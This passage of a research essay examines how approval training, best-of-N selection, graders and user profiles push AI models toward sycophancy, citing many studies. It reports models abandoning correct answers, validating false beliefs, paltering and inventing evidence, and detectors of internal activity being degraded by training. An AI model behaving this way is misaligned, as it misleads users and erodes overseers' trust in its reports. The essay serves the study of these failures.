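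Answers tilt toward the user, whatever the user believes. Suppose raters prefer answers that side with the tenant when the tenant asks about the scratched door, and with the landlord when the landlord asks. The training data then represent both sides equally, but the reward model learns to score answers higher when they side with whoever is asking, so balancing the data between tenants and landlords would not help. Retained experts show a similar pattern when they would have leaned the other way for the other client. Raters might favour the user out of kindness or because they share the user's mistake, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the tilt is stronger when people rate answers to their own questions.

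### How rewards change the answers

Reinforcement learning then starts from the model that has learned by imitation. Write P(y) for the probability that this starting model gives answer y, and Q(y) for the probability after training. Training looks for the Q that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average reward under Q – D / β

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q has moved from P. It is the average of ln(Q(y) / P(y)) over the trained model's answers. β is the strength of the training. When β is large, the penalty for moving away from the starting model is small.

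At the best possible Q, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. That means r(y) – ln(Q(y) / P(y)) / β must be the same for every answer, which rearranges to:

Q(y) = P(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

Here exp is the exponential function, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward × strength), then rescales the results.

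Suppose the starting model agrees with the user about muscle and fat in 20 answers out of 100 and corrects the user in the other 80. Agreeing answers get a reward of 1 and corrections get 0. At strength 1, the agreeing answers have a total weight of 20 × 2.72, or about 54, while the corrections still have a weight of 80. Agreement therefore rises from 20% of the total to 54/134, or about 40%. The same calculation gives the other results in this table.

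| Agreement before training | Answers that earn one unit more | Strength (β) | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Agreeing | 1 | 40% |
| 20% | Agreeing | 2 | 65% |
| 20% | Correcting | 1 | 8% |
| 1% | Agreeing | 1 | 2.7% |

Strength has no natural scale, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

Rewards usually vary within each group too. Let a be the share of agreeing answers before training. Let M₁ be the average of exp(β × r(y)) over the agreeing answers, and M₀ its average over the corrections. Then:

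change in agreement = a × (1 – a) × (M₁ – M₀) / Z

When the starting model sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects, everything here except M₁ – M₀ is positive. So agreement with the false belief rises exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀, that is, when agreeing answers carry more exponential weight on average. In the example at strength 1, M₁ is 2.72, M₀ is 1 and Z is 1.34, so agreement rises by about 20 percentage points.

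The factor a × (1 – a) explains why the model that started at 1% barely moved. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect almost disappears if a model is confident in what it knows regardless of what the user thinks. That is true under mild pressure, but at strength 5 the same model would go from 1% to 60%.

Because the weights are exponential, a few answers with very high rewards can reverse the result. Suppose agreeing answers still earn 1, while one correction in twenty is outstanding and earns 3 and the rest earn 0. Corrections then earn 0.15 on average, so average reward favors agreement. Training at strength 1 raises agreement from 20% to 26%, but at strength 2 the outstanding corrections get most of the weight and agreement falls to 8%. Likewise, a few flattering answers with exceptional rewards can increase agreement even when corrections earn more on average. The difference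 in average reward reliably predicts the direction of change only when training is weak.

### Picking the best of several answers

A developer can also use rewards without training the model on them. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

Best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, is much like a lawyer interviewing N experts and calling the most helpful one. If each expert has an independent 20% chance of holding a favourable view, a lawyer who interviews five will find at least one favourable expert 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Similarly, if agreeing answers always outscored corrections, a model that agrees with a false belief in 20% of its answers would show the user an agreeing answer 67% of the time under best-of-five, and 89% under best-of-ten. Real experts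 who trained in the same discipline and read the same file will often hold similar views, so interviewing more of them helps the lawyer less.

This is a selection effect, because neither the model nor the experts have changed. If the developer turns the selection off, agreement returns to 20%. By contrast, a model trained at strength 1 has drifted, because it agrees 40% of the time on its first try with no reward model present. A developer could also turn selection into drift by training the model to imitate the selected answers.

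Selection and training also respond differently to the size of rewards. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so agreeing answers that score a hundredth of a unit above every correction are chosen as often as those that score ten units above. Best-of-N also limits how much more likely an answer can become. Shapira and colleagues show that it multiplies an answer's probability by N × U^(N–1), where U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher. With five tries, an answer at the very top becomes five times as likely, and one in the middle becomes about a third as likely as before. A model that agrees 1% of the time can therefore agree only about 5% of the time under best-of-five, whereas training has no such limit.

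### How often real rewards favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models have the tilt, using trivia questions and questions about common misconceptions. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked if it was sure. The researchers generated 128 answers for each prompt. They gave the model hidden instructions to support the user in half of them and to put accuracy first in the other half. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored the answers.

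On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user's mistake received a higher average reward than answers that corrected it. The figure was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than fifteen times as many parameters as the smallest. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

Some of this gap may come from tone. The instruction to support the user probably made those answers more encouraging, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth. Not every prompt contained a clear mistake, either. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

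The researchers then tested whether the tilt predicted a change in behaviour. A different model wrote N ordinary answers to each prompt, without the hidden instructions, and a reward model picked the best one. As N grew, the winning answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a tilt toward agreement and less often on the other prompts. This result would have been almost mathematically certain if the researchers had measured the tilt on the same answers. The test was informative because the tilt carried over to another model's ordinary answers, so the tone of the instructed answers is unlikely to explain all of the tilt.

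That second model also agreed with users more after reinforcement learning than before it. This fits the theory, but a single before-and-after comparison can't show that tilted rewards were the cause.

### A penalty for agreeing

The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to subtract an amount λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. This multiplies M₁ by exp(–β × λ). Agreement stays at its starting rate if the reduced M₁ equals M₀, and solving for λ gives:

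λ = ln(M₁ / M₀) / β

If M₀ is at least as large as M₁, no penalty is needed and λ is zero. In the worked example, M₁ is exp(β) and M₀ is 1, so ln(M₁ / M₀) is β and λ is one unit at any strength. The penalty cancels the advantage of agreeing, so agreement stays at 20%.

There are many other ways to limit agreement, such as training the model less. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model, this penalty produces the one closest to the result of ordinary training, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty lowers the reward for every agreeing answer by the same amount, so training still favours the better answers among those that agree and among those that don't.

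The penalty only stops agreement from rising, so if the starting model agrees too often, the trained one will too. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that much of a model's agreement precedes this stage. A larger penalty would reduce agreement below the starting model's level. In the example, a penalty of two units at strength 1 would cut it to 8%.

Calculating λ for each prompt would take too much computing, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This penalty keeps agreement from rising on average, but not on every prompt. Suppose the reward is one unit higher for agreement on half the prompts and one unit higher for correction on the other half, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time on both. At strength 1, a shared penalty of about 0.3 keeps average agreement at 20%, but agreement rises to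 34% on the first half and falls to 6% on the second.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had tried something close to it in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to score how sycophantic an answer is, and subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. They then had a model give feedback on 300 poems and measured how far the feedback followed the user's stated opinion of each poem. When they used the ordinary reward to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the feedback followed the user's opinion more closely as the number of answers grew, whereas with the penalised reward it followed that opinion less closely. Because this experiment used the penalty only to choose among answers, it did not show how the penalty would work in training.

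Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, trained five models by reinforcement learning with a five-term reward, in which one term penalized agreement. The other terms rewarded the model for keeping its position under pressure, following the evidence in the prompt and getting facts right. Sycophancy fell in all five models, by up to 17 percentage points on a test where the user suggests a wrong answer.

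Mohsin and colleagues also had trouble with hedging, since a vague answer can avoid contradicting the user without openly agreeing. In one run, the model's answers became short and noncommittal. The researchers therefore first trained the model to imitate answers based on the evidence, and added a penalty for hedging. Penalizing only open agreement might have made the assistant more evasive without making it more honest.

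### The need for a reliable detector

To apply the penalty, a developer needs a detector for whether an answer agrees with the user and whether the user is wrong. If the detector classifies a correct user as wrong, the penalty discourages accurate answers. Suppose the starting model agrees with a correct user 80% of the time, and agreement earns one more unit of reward than disagreement. Ordinary training at strength 1 would raise agreement to 92%, but a one-unit penalty applied by mistake would hold it at 80%.

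There are good detectors of undeserved agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a grader that judges both whether the user's claim deserves agreement and how the answer responds to it. The grader matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 examples. On another 99 examples, it matched the experts' agreed judgment 93% of the time.

But even a detector that is usually right can fail under strong training. Suppose it catches 90% of the agreeing answers in the worked example and always misses the same 10%. Only the answers it misses keep their one-unit advantage. At strength 1, agreement rises only from 20% to 23%. At strength 5, it reaches 80%, and almost all of the agreeing answers are ones the detector misses.

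Shapira and colleagues note that agreement is often implicit or conveyed by selective framing. A detector that looks for explicit agreement could penalise an assistant for telling the tenant that scratches are ordinary wear, but miss an answer that quotes only the rules that help her. Training would then shift the assistant from agreeing openly toward presenting only the evidence that favours the user.

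A detector that reads the model's internal activity can also become less accurate, because training changes that activity. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) saw this when they trained a model to solve arithmetic puzzles without opening a forbidden file. They subtracted a detector's score from the reward. When training could directly adjust the activity that the detector read, the detector's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, where guessing would give 50%. When they blocked this direct adjustment, accuracy stayed between 87 and 90%. In both cases, a newly trained detector could still recognise the behaviour almost perfectly, so developers can restore accuracy by retraining their detectors during training.

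### When the training examples look neutral

The theory assumes ideal training, in which the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons, the optimisation has reached the best possible Q, and the answers to each prompt change only according to the rewards for that prompt. In a real model, all prompts share the same parameters, so training on one kind of question can change the answers to another. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a rival theory in which reward size matters less and sycophancy is a stable result of a model's mistaken picture of the world.

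Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a case in which training on unrelated examples made a model more likely to agree with users. They asked OLMo 3, an open model with public training data, factual questions that it answered correctly, then told it that it was wrong. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

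A search of the training pairs found no tilt toward agreement with the user. About 6% of the preferred answers agreed with the user, as did about 6% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred just 10.6% of the time.

The cause seems to have been which models wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a small model, and nobody had compared the two. When challenged, the large model abandoned correct answers 22.5 times as often as the small one. OLMo apparently learned to resemble the large model in this respect too, although the answers it trained on hardly ever showed a model abandoning a correct answer. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs with the labels swapped, so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate of abandoning correct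 answers fell to 0.6%.

This is consistent with the exponential formula, because the training may have created a hidden reward for giving way when challenged. But it means a developer can't rule out a rise in agreement by checking whether the training pairs favor it. It also shows that the rise doesn't require human approval, since no person chose the preferred answers.

Penalising individual answers does little when hardly any of them show the behaviour. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) generalises the agreement penalty by subtracting a classifier's score for any unwanted trait from the reward. When Fel and colleagues tried this kind of penalty on OLMo's preference training, it did no better than training the model less. They had more success finding a direction in the model's internal activity associated with sycophancy, and penalising the model when its preference between two answers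 depended on that direction. Sycophancy then stayed near its earlier level, and the model kept most of its gains from the training. The method also worked on larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters.

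## How much of an assistant's agreement comes from approval training

Rewarding approval can make a model agree with users more often, but an assistant goes through several kinds of training and could have learned to agree in any of them. To find out how much approval training contributes, researchers have to examine the data on people's choices and measure how often models agree with users before and after each stage.

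### The standard account

Researchers who blame approval training for sycophancy usually cite an Anthropic paper, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), which found sycophancy in all five assistants it tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one test, the user responded to the assistant's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and when the user named the wrong author of a famous poem, they often repeated the error.

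Developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause there. They took 15,000 of the crowd workers' comparisons from HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted the workers' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. More truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

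In the most quoted result, Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 on answers to users who held one of 266 misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a plain correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the sycophantic answer, which was the best of 4,096 attempts, while the plain correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the model usually scored it higher, though on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

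Crowd workers who compared the same kinds of answers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and weren't allowed to look anything up, so their mistakes suggest that they were fooled by well-written falsehoods rather than drawn to answers that agreed with them.

Optimising for the reward model's scores had mixed effects. As reinforcement learning went on, Claude 2 slanted its feedback further toward the user's opinion and repeated more of the user's mistakes. But when the same reward model was used to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated fewer of the user's mistakes and adopted fewer wrong suggestions. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues concluded only that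 human preferences were probably part of the cause. Yang and colleagues complain that later papers widely repeated this explanation without testing it against the earlier stages of training.

### Separating influence from firmness

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test on 13 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) from five model families. Every family included a base model and a released assistant. Two families, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, also had intermediate checkpoints, saved after imitation training (usually called supervised fine-tuning) and after preference training on pairs of better and worse answers.

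The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence supporting a wrong option. Most earlier studies only counted how often the answer changed. Yao and colleagues argue that this count depends on both how strongly the sentence influences a model and how firmly the model held its original answer, so they measured the two separately.

Suppose the right answer is C and the user writes, "I think the answer is B." Without that sentence, one model gives C three times the probability of B, while another gives it 90 times the probability. The *gap* is the natural logarithm of the ratio of C's probability to B's, so it is 1.1 for the first model and 4.5 for the second. The *push* is the amount by which the user's sentence reduces the gap. If the push is 2 for both models, the less certain one has a gap of –0.9 and answers B. The more certain one still has a gap of 2.5, or odds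 of about 12 to 1 in favour of C. Counting changed answers would suggest that the user influenced only the less certain model, although the push was the same for both.

Training a base model into an assistant made the gap about two to twenty times as wide, while accuracy on most tests changed by only a few points. So when the suggestion came with the question, the assistants changed their answers less often than their base models did, even though the suggestion influenced them no less.

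The base models already gave different weight to different sources. A professor's opinion shifted their answers more than that of a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time", and a user who insisted on an answer shifted them most. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons of this kind on four sets of questions, for each base model and its released assistants. The difference between sources went in the same direction in the base model and the assistant in 196 of 200 cases. Assistant training mostly changed the size of the differences. It roughly doubled or quadrupled the extra influence of a professor or the user in three model families, but changed it little in the Llama 3.1 family.

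Some of this influence isn't deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, yet its effect was between half and all of the professor's. It is also reasonable to give more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Only the weight these models gave to an insistent user resembles partisanship, and they gave it before anyone had rewarded them for approval.

### Giving way when the user objects

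The results were very different when the user objected after the model had answered. Yao and colleagues had the user reply, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," which gives no reason or alternative answer. They could test three base models this way, since the OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter. On most questions, the base models dropped at most 20% of their correct answers, and almost none when the gap was large, but Qwen 2.5's base model dropped more when the gap was small.

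All the assistants gave way more often than their base models, even when the gap was the same. On the 20% of questions with the smallest gaps, the released assistants dropped more than half of their correct answers, and Llama 3.1's assistant dropped nearly all of its. On the 20% with the largest gaps, they still dropped between 6% and 52% of their correct answers.

Naming an alternative had an even stronger effect. When "I think the answer is B" came with the question, the assistants switched to B on 12 to 52% of the questions they had got right. When the same sentence came as a reply to their answer, they switched on 61 to 100%. OLMo 2 switched on all the answers it had been most confident in. A model that switches as readily when it is nearly certain as when it is guessing can't be weighing the user's opinion as evidence. Yao and colleagues call this compliance. The Llama 3.1 base model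 did it too, switching about half the time however confident it had been.

Intermediate checkpoints of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 show that both models gave up correct answers after imitation training. Tülu 3 did so most at that stage and less after preference training, but preference training made OLMo 2 do it more. So a model can learn to give up correct answers before it has seen any of the comparisons between better and worse answers that preference training provides.

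These models were fairly small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and the test counted only the single letter they gave as an answer. A large assistant that reasons before it replies might behave differently.

### Where other studies disagree

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, put misleading cues into multiple-choice prompts, including a suggested answer, an irrelevant argument and worked examples with wrong answers. In four of five model families, the base model switched from the right answer to the suggested one at most 4% as many times as the assistant did. Llama 3.1's base model switched 11 times, and its assistant switched about 5,950 times. These counts don't adjust for the fact that a base model that got fewer questions right had fewer chances to switch. For OLMo 2, however, Gupta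 and colleagues also give the switching rate among questions the model had got right, which was 5.3% for the base model and 57.7% after imitation training.

This conflicts with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models switch more often than assistants when the suggestion comes with the question. Yao and colleagues try to reconcile the results by noting that Gupta's team counted switches and did not measure the push, but Yao's team also counted switches, so the conflict remains. Differences in the cues and exact prompts may explain it, but neither paper tests this. Both teams agree that OLMo 2 was already easy to sway after imitation training.

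The exception in Gupta and colleagues' experiment was Qwen 2.5, whose base model switched about one and a half times as often as its assistant. Qwen's developers had used earlier assistants to filter the base model's training text and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may explain the result, though they couldn't test it. If they are right, comparing a recent base model with its assistant can understate the effect of assistant training, because the base model has already learned from assistants.

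Yang and colleagues tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, on three measures of sycophancy after every stage of their training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged, so the average change over all nine was about a quarter of a point. By the end of imitation training, each model already had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training.

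On a test of personal advice, the big increase came before approval training. The test counts how often a model validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise. Base models scored between 41% and 53%, and after imitation training they scored between 75% and 84%. For OLMo 3, the largest rise in agreement with users' stated opinions was 11.7 points, and it came in the final stage, which rewards the model for answers that a program can check.

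But when the user disputed a correct answer, Yang and colleagues' base models gave way 59 to 78% of the time, more often than the same models did after imitation training. Base models defer to claims in a text, so one reason may be that the user in this test supplied increasingly elaborate arguments and citations. However, Yao and colleagues also mention a study by Genadi's group in which smaller base models dropped their answers about half the time after a bare objection, so it is still unclear how well base models keep to their answers when challenged.

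The strongest evidence against Yang and colleagues comes from Blank and colleagues, who found that OLMo 3 gave in to the user far more often after preference training. Both teams studied the same model, but in Blank's test the user objected without giving any detailed argument.

| Study | Model | Test | Base model | After imitation training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | OLMo 3 | User argues against a correct answer | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
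| Yang and colleagues | Tülu 3 | User argues against a correct answer | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | OLMo 3 | Personal advice | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Blank and colleagues | OLMo 3 | User objects without an argument | Not measured | 12% | 32% |
| Gupta and colleagues | OLMo 2 | Misleading cue in the prompt | 5.3% | 57.7% | Not given |

Blank and colleagues also tested Tülu 3 and found, like Yao's team, that preference training made it give in to users slightly less often. They then repeated the preference training with the same prompts but different answers. A large model that often gave in to users wrote all the preferred answers, and a small model that rarely did wrote all the rejected ones. This time, preference training more than doubled the rate at which Tülu 3 gave in. Whether preference training adds sycophancy can therefore depend on which models wrote the answers,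 even with the same prompts and starting model.

None of this evidence measures the effect of human approval very directly, since no person chose the preferred answers in OLMo 3's preference training. But imitation training may have introduced that effect indirectly. Yang and colleagues note that stronger assistants, which developers had already trained on preferences, wrote much of the material that these open models imitate. Similarly, a new expert who learned to write reports by copying colleagues who had worked for the defence for years could pick up a slant from clients they had never met.

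### How much people prefer to be agreed with

Another way to test the standard account is to examine people's choices directly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured people's preference for validating answers, and it was fairly weak even among HH-RLHF's crowd workers, where it was strongest overall. Those workers preferred the more validating answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points; in the rest, the two answers were equally validating. Among Community Alignment's annotators, the gap was only 1.5 points.

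Excluding ties, the more validating answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. If every pair had the same odds, 59% would give agreement an advantage of about 0.36 units of reward. A slight preference can have a large effect if a developer optimises for it hard enough. In the earlier example of a model that agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, that advantage would raise agreement to about 26% at training strength 1 and about 60% at strength 5.

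Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right, though. When the user made a valid factual claim, the gap was more than 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. In those cases, people who preferred the answer that agreed were preferring the correct answer. Still, a reward model trained on many such choices could learn to favor agreement even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model on the data to test it.

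Among Chatbot Arena visitors, who judged their own conversations, the gap rose from 7.8 points when little depended on the user's claim to 16.3 when a lot did. Among the crowd workers, who only imagined being the user, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. The two collections contain different questions, so the stakes may not explain the difference. But we would expect this pattern if people want agreement most when the problem is their own, and it fits the earlier finding that Arena visitors liked having plainly unsound moral claims validated much more than crowd workers did.

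### Graders that value support

Automated graders can reward agreement without any person choosing it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched a list of values that AI assistants express in real conversations and picked 20 that seemed likely to make a grader favour sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They had Claude Opus write grading criteria for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

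The researchers trained a small Llama model to meet each set of criteria, and trained it again to meet criteria that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the chosen values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained toward the opposites. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. Compared with a neutral grader, the chosen values added only about 2 points.

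The average difference was 0.3 points after 10 steps, 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, and it was still growing when training stopped. But the researchers had chosen these values because they expected them to cause problems. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment is good evidence that a well-meant grading rule can teach sycophancy, but we can learn little from it about how often this happens in real products.

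### Telling the assistant about the user

An assistant can also become more agreeable without further training. Many products give the assistant a short profile of the user before each question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 finished models on about 3,300 messages, each written in the voice of an invented person and designed to invite undeserved agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average when a one-paragraph profile of that person came directly before the message, but changed little when the profile described somebody else.

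The profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). The effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. Conversations about a person's life increased agreement somewhat even without a profile, while a long series of maths, science and coding questions slightly reduced it.

The models also responded to signs of what the user wanted to hear. Without a profile, they agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, but only 14% of those from users who seemed open to it. An expert who softens an opinion for a touchy client makes the same mistake.

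Without a profile, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%, with some Claude models close to zero. The models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were much newer than the assistants Sharma and colleagues had tested, though developers have since released stronger ones. Some developers have nearly eliminated sycophancy on single messages like these, so it can't be an unavoidable result of turning a base model into an assistant.

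Assistants can be more likely to give in during a longer exchange. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six older assistants, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. When the user asked if they were sure, they changed 4 to 11% of their judgments. When the user asserted the opposite, they changed 15 to 34%, and they abandoned right answers about three times as often as they corrected wrong ones. As in Yao and colleagues' experiment, a user who named another answer had much more influence than one who only expressed doubt.

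### When users supply the reward

The best-known case of training on users' approval is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". The update added a reward based on users' ratings, but it also changed how the model handled memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

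OpenAI also released the update because of users' approval. A small group of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

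So user approval affected this assistant twice. Ratings changed the model during training (drift), and then user tests helped the company choose that model over the previous one (a selection effect). Even without thumbs-up ratings in training, a developer could end up with a flattering assistant by always releasing the version users like best.

This episode is weaker evidence than an experiment because OpenAI did not report retraining the model with only the new reward removed, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The explanation is still plausible, because Meta's experiment with hearts also showed that a reward based on users' reactions can change an assistant's manner and make it less helpful.

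Experiments on users suggest why their ratings would push in this direction. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 assistants with human advisers and found that the assistants affirmed users' actions 49% more often. This figure is relative, so if the human advisers affirmed the user's actions in 40 cases out of 100, the assistants would do so in about 60.

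Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. A single conversation with a sycophantic assistant made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Yet participants preferred the agreeable assistants, trusted them more and were more willing to use them again, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*. Training on a thumbs-up given after such a conversation would reward the harmful advice.

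Hall and Hart reported a similar result in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. Lee (2026) describes the experiment in a Korean-language essay, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*. Each of 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default settings. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were more interested in using it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking more fully.

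The default chatbot had similar effects to the validating one. This suggests that ordinary assistants are already near the agreeable end of the range, but it doesn't show why. Participants had only one conversation, on one kind of problem. People who rely on an assistant for months might come to value one that challenges them. Participants also had no chance to find out whether the agreeable advice was bad.

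### The part of the second premise that holds

The second premise was that approval training puts assistants under pressure similar to that on retained experts. This holds best when the approval comes from users. Users like assistants that agree with them, even when the agreement doesn't help them, and the GPT-4o update suggests that rewarding this preference can make an assistant noticeably worse within a single update.

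The premise is weaker for paid annotators, who have a real but small preference for agreement, much of it for agreeing with users who are right. Strong training could still magnify this preference. But in the open models that researchers have tracked through each stage of training, preference training sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it. Most of the increase over the base model had usually happened earlier, during imitation training.

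Approval training is therefore a cause of sycophancy, but the evidence doesn't support calling it the main one. This makes the assistant less like the expert, who would have no reason to favor the client's side without the client's money and influence. Even with no human ratings in its training, an assistant might keep much of its tendency to agree, because it could still learn this from the answers it imitates or from a grader told to value support.

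## From agreeing with the user to inventing evidence for the user

An expert who favours the client needs evidence to put before the court. The third premise is that approval training makes an assistant slant its evidence as well as its opinions, by leaving out facts, misleading people with true statements or making things up. Researchers can test for undeserved agreement when they know the user is wrong. It is harder to show that evidence is partisan, because language models also omit and invent things for reasons unrelated to taking sides.

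### The forms a slanted answer can take

An assistant can mislead the tenant whose dog scratched the door with selective evidence, by quoting only the rules that help her. It can also mislead her by saying something true that implies something false. For example, "Landlords can't charge for ordinary wear, so point that out when you write to him" is correct about the law but implies that a dog's scratches are ordinary wear.

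*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls such misleading truths *paltering*. Its example is an adviser who mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risks, so paltering overlaps with selective evidence. The paper also covers weasel words, such as "many experts say", and empty rhetoric, which sounds good and adds nothing. An *unverified claim* is a confident assertion with no support, such as telling the tenant that local courts usually side with tenants about scratches. Even if that is true, the assistant has given her no reason to believe it.

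An assistant that invents evidence makes up support that the user's position lacks, such as the fictitious *Harlow v. Denby*. Inventions are the easiest of these problems to catch, because anyone can search for the case and not find it. The tenant would notice an omission only if they already knew the rule about pets.

### Errors that favour nobody

Language models state falsehoods even when nobody has a stake in the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

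They explain why a base model would make such errors even if its training text contained none. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of true statements and random false ones, and we count the model as accepting a statement if it gives that statement more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when it writes its own statements then has a lower limit:

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test it gets wrong) – V / E – δ

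V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of false ones, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are, which is usually small for a base model. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so V / E is small too. A model that misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays will therefore get at least about 20% wrong when it states birthdays itself. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% wrong.

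Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 25% chance of being right averages a quarter of a point by guessing and gets nothing for admitting it doesn't know. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose half a point on average. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to stop penalising uncertainty, because developers tune their models to do well on them.

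Approval training can also encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. But an annotator who cares only about confidence would reward a made-up case for the landlord as readily as one for the tenant. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that training on feedback has reduced some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. As with InstructGPT, though, the falsehoods that remain could still favor the user.

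### Wrong answers that became more convincing

The study most often cited for invented evidence is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It used two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another small model wrote a program to solve a problem.

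For reading, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on annotator feedback (evaluators' judgments from an earlier experiment) and the other on user feedback (Chatbot Arena votes). For programming, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed each problem's two easiest tests. This was meant to imitate human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

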